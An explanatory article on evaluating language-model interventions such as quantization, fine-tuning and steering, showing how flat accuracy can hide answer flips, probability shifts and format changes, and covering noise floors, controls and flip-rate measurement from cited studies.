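# How to measure what an intervention changes in a language model when its accuracy stays the same

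## Why accuracy can stay flat while the model's outputs change

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. People usually modify a model after its developer has trained it. They shrink it to fit a smaller machine, train it further on their own data, correct a fact in it, or steer its behaviour while it runs. Any deliberate change like these is an intervention, and the model before the change is the baseline model. The usual evidence that an intervention did no damage is that accuracy stays about the same, where accuracy is the share of correct answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. But accuracy can stay the same while the changed model answers many of the questions differently, assigns much less probability to its answers, or replies in another language.

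The main kinds of intervention are these:

- Compression makes a model smaller or cheaper to run. Quantization stores its weights (the numbers fixed in training) with fewer bits, pruning sets some of them to zero, and layer removal deletes whole stages of the computation.
- Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, often for a particular subject or style of response.
- Knowledge editing alters the weights so that the model gives a different answer about a chosen fact.
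- Unlearning aims to stop a model from reproducing particular material or using particular knowledge.
- Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, and leaves the weights alone.

### From probabilities to a score

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, a model computes one number *z*, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

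p(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The results are all positive and add up to 1. They form the next-token distribution, and the token with the highest probability is the model's top choice, or arg-max.

To write a response, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is picked about 30% of the time. Temperature is a setting that divides the logits before the softmax. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the top token, and temperature zero means greedy decoding. Greedy decoding should give the same response every time, but *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) points out that rounding errors can make the same model respond differently on different hardware or in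 a different batch of requests. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the intervention changed it.

A benchmark scores each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and accuracy is the average of those scores. In MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the model produces a letter and the scoring program checks it against the answer key. When the options are longer pieces of text, the program typically computes the probability the model gives each one, adjusts for length, and takes the highest as the model's answer. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) scored three benchmarks by comparing option probabilities in this general way, without sampling, and repeated runs gave identical results.

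Scoring a free-text benchmark takes an extra step, because a program must extract the final number from the model's response or run the code it contains against tests. Extraction can fail even when the response contains the right answer, so a change of format can look like a loss of knowledge. For example, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, describe code-specialised models that may answer a question about a US president and then continue into program code, which makes the answer hard to extract.

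Far more often, reducing the outputs to an accuracy score hides a change. The model may gain as many correct answers as it loses. Probabilities may shift without changing the top choice. One wrong answer may replace another, or the wording and tone may change. The benchmark may also contain no questions about the behaviour that changed.

### How gains cancel losses

Suppose two models answer the same *N* questions. Both get *R* of them right and both get *W* wrong. A loss is a question that only the baseline model gets right, and a gain is one that only the changed model gets right; call their numbers *L* and *G*. Then

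baseline accuracy = (*R* + *L*) / *N*

changed accuracy = (*R* + *G*) / *N*

change in accuracy = (*G* − *L*) / *N*

Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. Accuracy stays the same when the intervention produces as many new correct answers as new errors, whether there are three of each or three hundred.

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) write the same identity in a form that separates the number of changes from their direction. If *V* = *G* + *L* is the number of questions that changed between right and wrong (answer flips), and *f* is the fraction of those flips that are gains, the change in accuracy is *V*(2*f* − 1)/*N*. When *f* is one half, the change is zero for any *V*. The identity is exact when every question counts equally, but holds only approximately for benchmarks that average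 within subject categories first and then across them.

Rababah and colleagues illustrate the point with two models that both score 75%, where 15% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. For a benchmark of 100 questions that gives:

| | Changed model right | Changed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 60 | 15 losses | 75 |
| Baseline wrong | 15 gains | 10 | 25 |
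| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Rababah and colleagues also calculate how much two models with the same accuracy can differ in which questions they get right. If both have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. At 60% accuracy, both models may be right on as few as 20% of the questions, so up to 40% of the answers can change from right to wrong and another 40% from wrong to right. At 95%, at most 5% can change in each direction. So when the baseline already does very well on a benchmark, unchanged accuracy can hide only a few of these flips, though it may hide other changes.

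Measured cases fall well within these limits. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks with 512 questions each. Averaged over the tasks and two training runs, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, although about one answer in fourteen changed between right and wrong.

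Harmon and colleagues argue that, for knowledge, it matters which questions a model gets right even when the total is the same, because facts are not interchangeable. A model that forgets one president has not made up for it by recalling another. They also caution that some right answers are lucky guesses, so answers can change without any change in knowledge. If two models guess independently on two-option questions, the comparison will on average show losses on a quarter of them (½ × ½), where only the first model is right, and gains on another quarter, where only the second is.

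### How probabilities move under an unchanged answer

Cancellation at least requires some answers to flip. Probabilities can shift a long way with no flip at all. Take one constructed question with three options, of which A is right:

| Option | Baseline model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Under greedy decoding, both models answer A and score 1. Under sampling, the chance of a right answer falls from 60% for the baseline to 40% for the changed model. Over a hundred questions like this one, both models would have 100% accuracy under greedy decoding, but about 60% and 40% under sampling.

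Lowering the temperature does not necessarily narrow the difference between the two models. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. At that temperature, the intervention reduces the chance of a right answer from 78% to 46%. The two models converge again only as the temperature approaches zero. The intervention has also shrunk the top margin, the gap between the first and second choices, from 0.30 to 0.05, so a much smaller further disturbance would now be enough to change the greedy answer.

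The same thing happens in real models. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, quantized a 7-billion-parameter model, Teuken-7B, to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. Accuracy went from 68.9% to 68.7%, and 4.84% of the answers flipped. The total variation between the original and quantized models' next-token distributions was 0.56, so 56% of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This was measured over the whole vocabulary at the end of the prompt, while accuracy was measured by scoring the full text of each option. Some of the 56% may well have moved between tokens unrelated to either option.

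*Before The Flip* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images and compares their scores for YES and NO before and after quantization. The scores shifted, but in one of the models, LLaVA, only 265 of 9,000 answers changed at 4 bits.

At the extreme, a model's top choice may not depend on the question at all. Qamar and colleagues found that two small models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, answered "True" to every question in a true-or-false reading test. Both scored 62.2%, the share of questions for which "True" is correct, at every level of compression down to 2 bits, with no flips. An intervention too weak to change that constant answer would almost always leave such a score unchanged.

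### How outputs change outside the score

If a scoring program gives every wrong answer 0, accuracy stays the same when a model replaces one wrong answer with another. For example, if the right answer to a sum is 18, a model that used to answer 20 and now answers 2,000 gets the same score as before. Changes in anything the program was not built to check, such as the response's length, politeness, layout or language, also leave the score the same.

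In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) found that an intervention changed the language of a model's responses, which accuracy doesn't measure, more than it changed accuracy. As Qwen2.5-7B solved grade-school maths problems in eleven languages, they edited the part of its activations that varies with language, on the theory that this variation interferes with reasoning. Accuracy rose from 62.80% to 65.75%, but the share of responses in the language of the problem fell from 99.82% to 80.58%. The share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.62% to 53.82%.

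The edit may have raised accuracy because the model drifted into languages it handles better, not because it improved at mathematics. A control experiment supports this simpler explanation. Punglia and colleagues kept the model and the problems the same but replaced the worked examples and the answer cue in the prompt with Chinese versions. Across nine other languages, accuracy rose by 3.42 points, while the share of responses in the requested language fell by 95.45 points.

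### How a benchmark misses what it does not contain

A set of maths problems doesn't measure how a model handles a long conversation or how readily it refuses a request. Adding more benchmarks helps only if researchers examine the results separately. *CapTrack* (2026), an evaluation of what models forget when developers train them further, compares results for separate groups of capabilities with a single average over all benchmarks. Models whose average had barely moved often showed substantial losses in particular groups, most of all in robustness, behavioural preferences and consistency over several turns of conversation. Gains on other benchmarks offset these losses in the average, just as gains and losses on individual questions can cancel within one benchmark.

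Even separate scores cover only the behaviours that someone thought to test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method that doesn't require anyone to name the affected behaviour in advance. It gives the original and modified models the same prompts, collects their free-form responses, generates hypotheses about how the responses differ, and tests those hypotheses statistically.

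### Perplexity is an average too

Reports on compressed models often also give perplexity, which does use the probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next in an existing text. A lower perplexity is better. A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of 0.4 would have a perplexity of 1/0.4, or 2.5.

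If an intervention halves the probability of one token, from 0.4 to 0.2, and doubles that of another, from 0.4 to 0.8, their product is still 0.16, so the perplexity over those two tokens is still 2.5. Offsetting changes cancel in perplexity just as gains and losses cancel in accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about compressed models. Perplexity also depends only on the probability of the actual next token, so probability can shift among the other tokens without affecting it.

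Lower perplexity also doesn't guarantee more right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) explains that a less accurate model can have the lower perplexity if its confidence is better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities more closely match how often it is right.

### "How good is it?" and "how different is it?"

Accuracy compares a model's answers with an answer key, and perplexity compares its predictions with an existing text. Dutta and colleagues call these capability measures, which show how good a model is. A distance measure compares the changed model with the baseline model to show how different it has become. The number of answer flips is a distance measure, although counting flips requires an answer key. KL divergence, an average log ratio between the two models' probabilities, is another, and it doesn't require one.

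If the changed model gives exactly the same outputs as the baseline on some set of inputs, it is exactly as good on those inputs. When the outputs differ, the size of the difference doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. An intervention that produces fifty gains and no losses flips as many answers as one that produces fifty losses and no gains. Nikolić and colleagues compared compressed versions of two models and found that KL divergence tracked how many answers had changed but was only weakly related to whether they had changed for the better.

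Whether accuracy or the change in outputs matters more depends on the purpose of the intervention. A compressed model is normally meant to behave like the original, so any difference is unwanted, even one that raises the score. Some uses depend only on agreement between the two models. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, mentions systems that reuse stored outputs and tests that compare one version of a model with the next. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the model on its target task, so a distance measure is useful mainly for detecting changes outside that task. If a model will only do work that closely resembles the benchmark, with its answers chosen in the same way, accuracy may be enough.

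## Set up the comparison and measure the noise

Researchers need to write down what should change before they compute anything, because the meaning of a difference depends on the purpose of the intervention. A compressed model that will replace the original should behave exactly like it. Researchers willing to accept a small drop in score should also decide beforehand how large it can be. An edited or steered model should change only in the intended way. In a causal experiment, researchers alter a model's internals only to learn what they do. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, added a vector to the activations of Gemma-3-27B, an open model, while it chose between two tasks. They wanted to know how much this would shift its choice, and no result would have counted as damage.

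Writing the expectations down first also makes any later reinterpretation visible. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, fixed their predictions and scoring programs before each GPU run. One of their averaging methods looked good on the first model, but they had picked it after seeing that model's data. So they set a pass mark and tried the method on two new models, where it passed in 10 of 12 cases.

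### Prompts on target, close to it and far from it

Suppose an edit should make a model place the Louvre in Lyon. Three sets of prompts test different things:

| Prompt set | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| On target | "Which city is the Louvre in?", in several wordings | Whether the edit worked |
| Closely related | "Which city is the Musée d'Orsay in?" | Whether the edit spread to its neighbours |
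| Unrelated | "What is 17 × 6?" | Whether the edit did general damage |

A model that now answers "Lyon" to every question about a museum would get full marks on the first and third sets, so only the closely related prompts would reveal the fault. An edit that did nothing would also get full marks on the third set. The closely related prompts need the most thought, because some of their answers should change too. For example, if the Louvre is in Lyon, the river beside it is no longer the Seine.

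Prompts also need to leave room for the change you want to measure. A question that the baseline always gets right can show a loss but never a gain. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore used separate sets of maths problems to look for gains and losses in models trained on their own answers. For losses, they picked 1,163 problems from a pool of 10,999, favouring those that the baseline, Qwen3-8B, solved about half the time. Answers to such problems flip easily between right and wrong, which makes damage visible, but their flip rate is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary problems.

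A set can also be too small. In the same study, training appeared to make the model 10 percentage points less likely to refuse on a short refusal test, but Xu and colleagues attributed this drop to the test's small size.

### Fixed text or free responses

Under teacher forcing, both models score the same fixed text. The preceding tokens are identical at every position, so a difference between the models' next-token distributions can't come from an earlier difference in wording. Felicio generated responses from each original model with greedy decoding, then scored the compressed copies on those responses. Models without instruction training tended to get stuck repeating themselves, so Felicio used existing text for them.

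Under free generation, each model writes its own response, and one different token changes the context for every token after it. If two models have the same top choice at 99% of positions and the disagreements are independent, the chance that they write identical 100-token responses is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 tokens, it is below 1%. Comparing whole responses therefore mixes the size of the original change with its effects on later tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing token probabilities across repeated runs only up to the point where the first run diverged.

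Teacher forcing can also make an intervention look more successful than it is. Evaluators sometimes test a knowledge edit by joining the question to the expected answer and running the model once over both, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes. The model then predicts the second word of the answer after seeing the correct first word, even if it would have written a different first word. In the experiments in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), every editing method did worse when the model had to write the answer itself, and the weaker methods' scores fell the most.

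If an intervention makes a model open with a refusal, teacher forcing shows a shift in the first few tokens, but the fixed text then continues as if the model had agreed to help. Most projects therefore need both teacher forcing, to locate and measure the change, and free generation, to see what a user would receive.

### Differences in format that look like differences in behaviour

The chat template, system prompt, decoding settings, length limits and rules for extracting answers have to be the same for both models. A chat template is a set of markers that software adds to a message before the model receives it, to separate the user's words from the model's. The software may also add a system prompt, which holds standing instructions.

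Mismatches can change a score by tens of percentage points. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model recorded as Qwen3-14B scored between 75.2% and 77.2% on MMLU in three compatible set-ups. A fourth set-up kept the chat template but read the answer from the probabilities of the option letters at the first position of the response. The template did not reliably put the letter there, and the score fell to 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In another experiment, one saved set of responses scored between 54.59% and 90.37% under three extraction rules.

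Using the same prompt for both models is not always enough, because an intervention can change how much a model depends on the prompt's format. *Augur* (2026) tested models that choose one of five actions on a proposed product change. Under the prompt used in the finished application, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B got 8 of 11 cases right (73%), the best of three models. Under a generic prompt, it named actions that were not among the five and got none right. Fine-tuning had tied the model's output format to one prompt, but someone who tested only the generic prompt would have concluded that it had ruined the model's judgement. Even with only 11 cases, a fall from eight right to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

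Length limits cause a similar error. Xu and colleagues found that under a fixed limit on response length, the most effective training method appeared the most destructive because it had also changed the style of the responses. They caught this by recording how many responses the limit cut off at each stage.

Lenient scoring can favour one of the models. The public leaderboard of *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) used to read a model's answer from a marked box and, if there was no box, search the text for an option letter, so models that used the box less often were scored more leniently. The leaderboard's maintainers now publish both strict and lenient scores, along with how often the scoring program could read an answer. If that rate changes after an intervention, the difference in accuracy may be due to format.

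Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change which tasks a model passes, even when its accuracy barely moves. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 tasks that required a correctly formed call to a software tool, each in four wordings with the same meaning. Each model's accuracy stayed within about two percentage points across the wordings, but the tasks it passed changed considerably. The typical spread of task-by-task differences was 11 to 58 times larger between wordings than between repeated runs of one wording. An evaluator counting the tasks that flip between pass and fail should therefore keep the wording fixed, then repeat the comparison in a second wording to check whether the result holds.

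### Why a model can differ from itself

Even with everything matched, rounding errors can make the baseline answer differently on two runs at temperature zero, as Kübler and colleagues pointed out. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

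Rounding has this effect because computers keep a limited number of digits, which makes the result depend on the order of additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. According to Thinking Machines, repeating exactly the same batch gives the same result, but a user of a shared server doesn't control how many other people are sending requests.

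Later measurements show that fixing the batch does not always remove the noise. Fu and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts and found that the variation grew as the batch size rose from 2 to 16, on all four models and all four kinds of processor. Lu and Ni found that batch size hardly mattered between 8 and 256 as long as the software kept the same choice of kernels, and that changing the kernels brought the noise back. Both findings can hold if batch size matters mainly because it changes which kernels run. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, a paper mainly about the distance between two inference engines, also found that one widely used kernel library was noisy even when a request ran alone in a fixed batch.

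Such small rounding errors change an answer only when two tokens are nearly tied. If only two tokens have any real probability, the probability *p* of the first depends on the gap between their logits, and a small change δ in that gap moves *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. With δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025 and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.001. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts across the whole range of probabilities, but the probabilities varied noticeably only in the middle of it.

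Two logits can also tie exactly, because many models run in bf16, a 16-bit number format coarse enough to round different values to the same number. Felicio found exact ties for first place at between 0.15% and 6.21% of greedy decoding steps, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the difference between two runs of the baseline under the same procedure. Xu and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 200 maths problems with greedy decoding. Fifteen verdicts changed, 6 from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong. If the second run had come after training, it would have looked as if training had broken more answers than it fixed. In the previous section, fine-tuning flipped about 7% of a smaller model's answers on other tasks. Here 7.5% flipped without any intervention, so a flip rate of that size is hard to interpret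 without the noise floor for the same model and test.

The floor varies widely between tests, as further figures from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) and *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) show:

| Test at unchanged weights | Comparison | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting bank customers' queries (*The Winner's Curse*) | Separate runs | 0% |
| Grade-school maths (*The Winner's Curse*) | Separate runs | Up to 9.3% |
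| Tool calls (Chen and colleagues) | Ten runs | 0.7% to 2.7% changed at least once |
| 225 multiple-choice questions (*Factorized Context Attention*) | Batches of 8 against single requests | 5 or 6 questions |
| 200 maths problems (Xu and colleagues) | Two runs, 64 requests at once | 8.0% |
| The same 200 problems (Xu and colleagues) | Two runs, one request at a time | 2.0% |

Maths problems with long written solutions are the noisiest, since each extra token is another chance of a near tie. The noise floor therefore has to be measured on the same benchmark, and with the same statistic, as the intervention. Lu and Ni measured KL divergence between runs of Qwen3-8B with different kernels and got 0.17 to 0.22 nats per 768-token sequence (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). By comparison, quantizing Mistral-7B produced a divergence of 0.127 nats per 256-token sequence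 at 8 bits and 12.1 at 4 bits, in a calculation precise enough to avoid this noise. Although the models and sequence lengths differ, kernel noise is clearly large enough to blur an 8-bit effect but not a 4-bit one.

One repeat evaluation is too few to establish the noise floor. Xu and colleagues counted a problem as gained if a model never solved it in 128 sampled attempts but solved it at least once in a later evaluation. When they evaluated the untrained model again, it "gained" 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved. It solved each of the seven only once, so requiring two correct attempts removed every false gain in that comparison. But across all 110 ordered pairs of eleven evaluations of the untrained model, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the problems overall, and on 13.6% in the worst pair.

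Researchers can reduce this noise in two ways. The first is to make the arithmetic repeatable, using kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 of the Feynman responses were identical under such kernels, though in a separate speed test the optimised version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. People testing a model on another company's server can rarely choose the kernels. In *Instability Floors* (2026), temperature zero removed the noise for three of four models on the auditors' own machines but not for a hosted one. The second way is to sample each question many times and compare how often each model gets it right. The untrained model changed state on 18.9% of the 1,163 sensitive problems when judged by single greedy responses. That fell to 0.8% when Xu and colleagues took 128 samples per problem and counted a change only if the success rate moved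 clearly past the halfway mark.

Repeatable arithmetic removes the noise between runs, so the floor is zero and any flips come from the intervention. But near ties remain, and any change to the weights, however trivial, can tip them. The flips therefore need not reflect anything particular about the intervention.

### Control interventions

A control intervention disturbs the model by a similar amount but leaves out the ingredient under study. Gilg and colleagues believed that they had found a vector representing how much the model favours a task. They added it to the activations for task A and subtracted it from those for task B. As they varied the strength from negative to positive, the share of responses that chose task A rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Without that control, the result could have meant that any strong push on a task's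 activations changes the choice. They also ran every pair of tasks in both orders, so that a habit of picking whichever task came first would not be mistaken for a preference. They chose the range of strengths to display after looking at the results, so the extremes call for some caution, but the contrast with the random vector does not.

For compression, the matching control is random noise in the weights. Felicio compared standard compression methods with such noise and measured how far each moved the gap between the top two tokens for a given KL divergence. The compression methods moved it 0.915 to 1.005 times as far as the noise did, so random damage of the same size has about the same effect. Without the noise control, a researcher might have credited a pruning method with some special effect on close decisions.

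The corresponding control for fine-tuning is a second copy of the model, trained on the same number of neutral examples with the same settings. If a model fine-tuned on medical questions refuses fewer requests, the cause may be the medical content or the further training itself. If the neutral copy also refuses fewer requests, the drop can't be attributed to the medical content.

Xu and colleagues used a related design to separate the effect of the training answers' source from the effect of the amount of training. They trained some copies of the model on their own answers and others on a stronger model's, keeping the problems, volume and evaluation the same. Among 22 problems that the baseline almost never solved, the copies trained on the stronger model's answers improved on 8 to 11, while those trained on their own answers improved on 0 to 2, a gap that more training alone can't explain.

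The intervention itself also needs repeating, since fine-tuning depends on random choices such as the order of the examples. When Xu and colleagues repeated one training method with different random seeds, the number of losses per gain ranged from 0.55 to 1.53. Depending on the seed, a single run could have shown nearly twice as many gains as losses, or more losses than gains.

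## Count the answers that changed

The most direct way to look behind an unchanged score is to line up both models' answers question by question and count the ones that differ. The evaluator has to save every answer from both models for this, because the scores alone don't say which questions each model got right. Suppose the baseline gets 700 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right and the changed model gets 698:

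| | Changed model right | Changed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right (700) | 620 | 80 losses |
| Baseline wrong (300) | 78 gains | 222, of which 60 have a different wrong answer |

The losses and gains add up to 158 flips, or 15.8% of the questions. Adding the 60 changes from one wrong answer to another gives 218 changed answers, or 21.8%. Researchers use "flips" for both totals, so a report should give the losses, gains and wrong-to-wrong changes separately. Someone who relies on the baseline's right answers will care most about the losses, while someone who wants an exact replacement for the baseline should look at all 218 changes.

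Changes from one wrong answer to another are less informative when the answers are free text, because two models rarely produce identical text and almost every pair of wrong answers would count as a change. Dutta and colleagues leave these changes out of their flip rate partly for this reason. On multiple-choice tests, including them would raise their flip rates by roughly 20% to 40%.

Many papers publish only the change in accuracy and the flip rate. Readers can calculate losses as half of (flip rate − change in accuracy) and gains as half of (flip rate + change in accuracy). In the example, the flip rate was 15.8% and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, so losses were (15.8 + 0.2)/2 = 8.0% and gains were (15.8 − 0.2)/2 = 7.8%.

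### Flips in compressed models

Dutta and colleagues made this measure prominent for compressed language models. They compared quantized versions of five chat models with the 16-bit originals. The models were Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Yi with 6 and 34 billion. The six quantization schemes were Bitsandbytes at 8 and 4 bits, GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits, SmoothQuant at 8 bits and AWQ at 4 bits. The seven main tasks were MMLU, two sets of science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), two tests of everyday reasoning (PIQA and HellaSwag), a test of what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) and a test of predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA).

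Accuracy moved by 2 points or less in 186 of the 196 comparisons in their tables, and the largest fall was 2.87 points. The flip rates were much higher. On MMLU, three of the schemes gave these changes in accuracy (in points) and flip rates:

| Model | Baseline accuracy | GPTQ, 8-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | Bitsandbytes, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | +0.08, 0.60% | −0.58, 8.26% | −1.51, 10.65% |
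| Llama-2-13B | 53.5% | +0.07, 0.43% | −0.14, 6.49% | −1.31, 8.09% |
| Llama-2-70B | 63.2% | −0.01, 0.26% | −0.45, 4.26% | −0.78, 5.65% |
| Yi-6B | 63.0% | +0.15, 1.40% | −1.53, 9.36% | −2.07, 10.90% |
| Yi-34B | 74.9% | +0.03, 1.05% | −1.71, 7.05% | −1.57, 7.44% |

The highest flip rate, 13.6%, came from Llama-2-7B under SmoothQuant on MMLU, but accuracy also fell by 2.36 points. Dutta and colleagues ran SmoothQuant in different software from the other schemes, which may have caused some of the flips. Llama-2-13B under 4-bit GPTQ is a better example of a hidden change, because 6.49% of its answers flipped while accuracy fell by only 0.14 points.

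Flip rates can also distinguish schemes with nearly the same accuracy. Yi-6B's MMLU accuracy stayed the same under 8-bit Bitsandbytes and rose 0.15 points under 8-bit GPTQ, but 3.62% of its answers flipped under Bitsandbytes and 1.40% under GPTQ. On each of the seven tasks, 8-bit GPTQ flipped at most 1.42% of the answers. Random noise between runs would have added flips under GPTQ too, so the noise floor on these tests was probably low.

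Harder tasks had more flips. Under 4-bit Bitsandbytes, flip rates ranged from 5.65% to 10.90% on MMLU and from 3.75% to 6.69% on PIQA, where the models score higher. The paper's text gives 8% to 16% for MMLU, which matches its separate table of all changed answers, including changes from one wrong answer to another. Larger models usually had fewer flips than smaller ones.

The flip rate also agreed closely with KL divergence, which Dutta and colleagues computed from the models' probabilities for every token of every answer option. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the two measures across combinations of model and compression scheme was 0.981, where 1 would mean that they ranked the compressed models identically. A flip rate takes no more computation than accuracy, and it can replace KL divergence when an evaluator has the answers but not the probabilities.

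Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern with other kinds of compression. As they removed more of Llama-2-13B's last layers, or pruned more of its weights, flips on MMLU rose steadily from the start, well before accuracy fell. They also tested grade-school maths problems, which need a written solution. Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% both before and after 8-bit quantization, but 12.4% of its answers flipped. Some of these flips may be noise, which can be high on such problems. At 4 bits, the model's accuracy fell to 50.3% and 31.7% of its answers flipped, with about four going from right to wrong for every one that went from wrong to right.

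### Longer conversations with the compressed models

Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench to test whether the changes affected ordinary responses. The benchmark has 80 two-part conversations, and GPT-4 scored each response out of ten. Depending on the scheme, Llama-2-70B's score fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, and Yi-34B's from 7.39 to between 7.05 and 7.34. Scores fell more in the second part of the conversation, where Llama-2-70B went from 7.35 to as low as 6.39.

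Some of the smaller models scored higher after compression. Llama-2-13B rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under SmoothQuant, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's judgements. But noise of that size could also explain much of the drop in the larger models' scores. All six versions of Llama-2-70B share one baseline score, so a lucky set of baseline responses would make all of them look worse.

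Dutta and colleagues also read the responses of Llama-2-70B themselves, found problems in about 30 and describe ten of them. For example, when asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit version included one from 1954 and left out one from 1997. They chose these examples because they contained errors, and they call their reading subjective, so the examples can't show how often such errors occur. In one version of the abstract, they write that compressed models are significantly worse on this test, but in the conference version they claim only that models with many flips are worse.

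### Why gains roughly match losses

Damage to a model corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils. This may seem strange, because two facts suggest that losses should far outnumber gains. On a four-option question, any change to a right answer is a loss, but a change to a wrong answer is a gain only if the new answer is the right option and not one of the two other wrong ones. Most models also start with more right answers than wrong ones on many benchmarks.

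Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance with the top margin, measured here between answer options. Compression, like rounding, mostly overturns close decisions. Models tend to be less sure when they are wrong, so their wrong answers have smaller margins and change more often. The MMLU figures for 4-bit Bitsandbytes fit this account:

| Model | Top margin when right | Top margin when wrong | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
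|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi-6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi-34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Before quantization, Llama-2-70B, for example, got 63.2% of the questions right and 36.8% wrong. Quantization made 5.0% of the right answers wrong, or 3.2% of all questions. It also changed 13.2% of the wrong answers, or 4.9% of all questions. If those changed answers were spread evenly across the other three options, a third of them would become right. That would gain 1.6% of all questions against the 3.2% lost, so accuracy would fall by 1.6 points.

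The actual fall was only 0.78 points, because about half of the changed wrong answers became right. The same calculation gives a share between 43% and 60% for the five models. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the remaining options not being equally likely. When a model narrowly picks a wrong option, the right one is often its second choice.

Whether gains and losses balance therefore depends on how many answers start out right, how much more often wrong answers change than right ones, and how often a changed wrong answer becomes right. None of these guarantees that gains and losses will be equal. They were no longer balanced in Command R+ at 4 bits, as we would expect if the damage was heavy enough to change confident answers.

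### Churn and negative flips

People who maintain machine-learning systems were counting changed predictions well before they compressed language models. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) considered systems that engineers repeatedly retrain with new data. It noted that each new version tends to correct some predictions and get others newly wrong, with no net benefit, and called these changes unnecessary churn.

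Later papers define churn as the share of all predictions that differ between two models, including changes from one wrong answer to another. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of one model with 90% accuracy and another with 91%. Churn is 1% if the only change is that the second model corrects some of the first model's mistakes. It reaches 19% if the two models never make a mistake on the same question. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn can never exceed the sum of the two error rates, which here is 10% + 9%.

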